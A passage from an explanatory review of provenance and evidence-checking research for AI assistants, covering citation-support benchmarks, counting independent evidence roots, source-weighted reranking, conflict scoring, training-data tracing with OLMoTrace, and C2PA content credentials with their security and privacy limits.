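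A language model would probably fill in most of these records, and it may add details of its own. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a judge model compared 288 notes by two Claude models with the stored memories they cited. At least 97% of each model's claims had full or partial support, but many of the partly supported claims got the central fact right and added a detail, often a time or a name, that the memory didn't establish. Liu and Zhao accept a note only if the evidence supports every claim in it and every link between those claims, which may help explain why they found so many more faults.

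### Does the cited page support the sentence?

Citation checking compares a sentence with the page it links to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as agents that search the web and write reports with links, using 130 research questions. Their software pairs each sentence with its citation, fetches the page and records whether the link works. A language model then judges whether the page covers the same topic and whether it supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for some of the models.

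| Model | Link works | Same topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Nearly every link opens a working page on the right subject, so a quick look is unlikely to reveal the errors. Longer searches made the citations less accurate. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

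The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because if a passage has one link at the end, the software applies it to all the earlier unlinked sentences, including background the model may not have meant to attribute to that page. Other tests have given better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 78% of the citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. It also found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, an error a support score can miss.

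Even a perfect citation check would not show whether the cited page is right. The *Cureus* sentence linking bixonimania to blue light would pass, because the preprint it cites makes that link.

A copy of a fact can support a sentence as well as the original does, but many benchmarks accept only one location as correct. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in long documents, such as a chart value that also appears in the summary. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, a needed fact also appeared outside the location marked as correct. On a second benchmark, giving credit for such copies reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems. A language model made the annotations, though two human reviewers agreed with most of those they checked.

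Yuan and colleagues also hid passages to see which ones an answer depended on. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked passage, but not when they hid every copy. This shows that those answers depended on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

### How many origins do the sources have?

A citation checker checks each page separately, so three links to rewrites of the same press release all pass. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found no benchmark that covered every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

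In a benchmark from October, *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) put each answer through a series of tests and grade it by the first one it fails. They applied this to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed a correctness check.

| Grade | First failure | Share of answers |
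|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant citation for the main claim | 9.0% |
| 2 | Only one source supports it | 1.6% |
| 3 | Several sources support it, but they share one evidence root | 33.2% |
| 4 | The sources conflict and the answer ignores this | 12.5% |
| 5 | The answer misstates what the sources agree on, or doesn't say which source supports which side | 9.8% |
| 6 | The answer settles a conflict badly, for instance by preferring older or weaker evidence | 0.8% |
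| 7 | None | 33.2% |

A third of these correct answers therefore appeared to have several sources but had only one. A language model finds the roots by tracing each page's support to its origin. Near-identical wording, the same unusual figures or a credit to the same news agency point to a shared root. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as separate roots, even if they concern the same event. The copy detector built by Metales and colleagues could do some of this grouping with less computation, but its groups don't show who copied whom.

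Few real answers reach the later tests, so the researchers built 1,160 cases covering every grade by rewriting real answers and sometimes adding documents to the search results. GLM-5.3-Flash, the best untrained model they tested as a judge, gave exactly the right grade 86.6% of the time. Training raised the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 38.3% to 83.9%, and it then used less than a sixth as much text per judgement as GLM.

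The trained judge was also used to reward another model for better-supported answers. On 512 questions, the average grade from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all, since the number of answers with grade 1 fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with a single root fell from 43% to 35%, a smaller but useful improvement.

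The grades measure how well an answer uses the documents it was given, and Zhao and colleagues say clearly that they don't measure truth. A rewrite that drops the agency's name and changes the figures can still be mistaken for a second root. The order of the grades is also debatable, since an answer that gives a bridge's opening date from the council's own records gets a 2, while one that ignores a contradiction between two websites gets a 4. The data are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the 33% may not apply elsewhere.

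### Giving reliable kinds of source more weight

A search system can also take the source into account before the model reads anything. In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do this:

score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source

Each source's similarity score is multiplied by a weight set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 therefore scores 0.57 and ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.45.

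The test was small, with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but "relevant" meant only that a document was on topic. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or two fewer in the 50 top-five places across all questions, and it rose on two of the ten questions. Conditions were favourable because every misleading document had an honest label, such as "AI-generated". Documents with false, more respectable labels were harder to suppress.

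Reputable sources also make mistakes. The *Cureus* article would have received the highest weight until its retraction. Ten newspaper reprints of a wrong agency story would each get the full weight of 0.75.

### Does the answer admit that its sources disagree?

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how an answer handles conflicting documents. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. With D⁺ for the number of supporting documents and D⁻ for the number of contradicting ones, the two scores are

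count score = claims with both D⁺ > 0 and D⁻ > 0 / all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a search returns five pages that date a bridge to 1931 and one that dates it to 1913. The answer "It opened in 1931" has a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 1/6, or 0.17. The answer "Five pages give 1931, but one gives 1913" scores zero on both, because a document that supports any part of a claim counts as supporting the claim. But if the software splits that sentence into two claims, the conflict can still raise the answer's scores.

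With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling step found 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test cases and correctly cleared 98% of the cases without a conflict. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test's own labels.

When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting documents, about 51% of its claims conflicted with some document. Instructions to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered this by only about one percentage point. Telling a model about the specific conflicts in its answer and asking it to try again helped more, raising the accuracy of four models by 1 to 4 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

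The main weakness is that every document counts equally. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer after the feedback because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was also illegal. Copies make this worse. If the five pages with 1931 all repeat one misprint, there is really only one source on each side, and the ratio should be 0.5.

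### Finding the text a model learned from

These tools need documents in the context. When a model answers from its parameters, there is no page to check, but a developer who still has the training text can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such a search, *OLMoTrace*, for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

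The software finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training text. The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Processing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. A judge model rated the relevance of the first document on the list at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

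The same software performs poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. For longer passages, the software scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. When more than ten documents contain a passage, the software picks ten at random. If a misprint has been widely copied, the user might therefore see ten pages that agree, with no indication that nine of them copied the tenth. Tracing is more useful to developers, who could use it to find false documents for a correction method like Penman's.

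### Who made this file?

Content credentials are signed records of how someone made and edited a file, usually a picture or a recording. Most follow the specifications of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera or an editing program lists facts such as the device, the time and any edits, then signs the list together with a digital fingerprint of the file. If anyone changes the protected parts later, the signature no longer matches.

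A valid signature ties the list to the holder of a particular key and shows that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't certify that the listed facts are true (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026) or reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). A signed press release therefore has a known evidence root but may still be wrong.

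The signatures are less secure than they should be. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The analysis found that an attacker could replace the time stamp without detection, and that some approved checking programs gave opposite results for the same file. In one case, someone had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. An unaltered image from an Arizona election office passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later.

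More often the record is missing. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), some social media sites strip it when a user uploads a file, and screenshots don't preserve it. An invisible watermark lasts longer but carries less information.

### What assistants offer in late 2026

In May 2026, VentureBeat reported the launch of memory sources, a ChatGPT feature that shows users some of the information used in a personalised answer. A panel under the answer can list the past chats, saved memories, files and connected emails that contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that it may not show everything. In the Harlow case, such a panel could have led the user back to the March conversation, which still contained the words "someone at the trade fair".

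Tools usually still link to the web pages and documents they cite. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic also offers developers citations that point to the exact characters in a source document, which makes checking easier.

Tools for identifying AI-generated files have spread faster. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of content credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark. The company extended the watermark to audio in July and began marking text in the European Union in October, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its help page links to a public site that checks images, audio files and PDFs for these marks. A negative result is weak evidence that a file wasn't AI-generated, because editing or sharing can remove the signed content credentials and the tool doesn't detect other companies' models, as OpenAI's developer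 guide explains. Britain's government began testing content credentials on some of its own material in October, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

These features help users find a stored remark, open a cited page or identify who made a file. They don't count the separate original sources behind a claim or record whether anyone has checked it, so a careful user still has to do both.

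### What the records cost

Recording who made a claim can expose that person. In an August 2026 Techdirt article, Masnick relays an example from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A claim record could leave out the name and keep only the details needed to judge the claim, such as "a driver who made the delivery". That protects the source but makes it harder to tell whether two reports came from the same person.

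Deleting a record may also take several steps. In ChatGPT, past chats remain even after a user deletes the remembered information and turns memory off. OLMoTrace can reveal personal details that were hard to find in the training text.

Claim records are short, so storing them is a much smaller problem than storing training text. OLMoTrace keeps its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. One of the stores in Kwon's tests saved whole conversations, which preserves who made each claim but also keeps everything else they said.

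The checks also take time. ConflictScore needed about 9.7 seconds per test case with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the work grows with the number of claims times the number of documents. An assistant could save time by waiting to run the check until someone is about to act on the answer, but an unchecked claim might enter a memory store before then.

Treating a claim as false because it has only one source does the most harm. Suppose claims start with an even chance of being true and a single report is right 80% of the time. A system that discards every claim with one evidence root then throws away four true claims for each false one. Some claims can't have a second root. A user is usually the only authority on whether they prefer window seats, and when a reporter is the first to uncover a fraud, no other report exists to confirm it. Keeping such a claim with the label "one root, not checked" loses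 nothing, provided that the model reading the label takes it into account. Kwon's results show that whether it does depends on the model and the exact wording.
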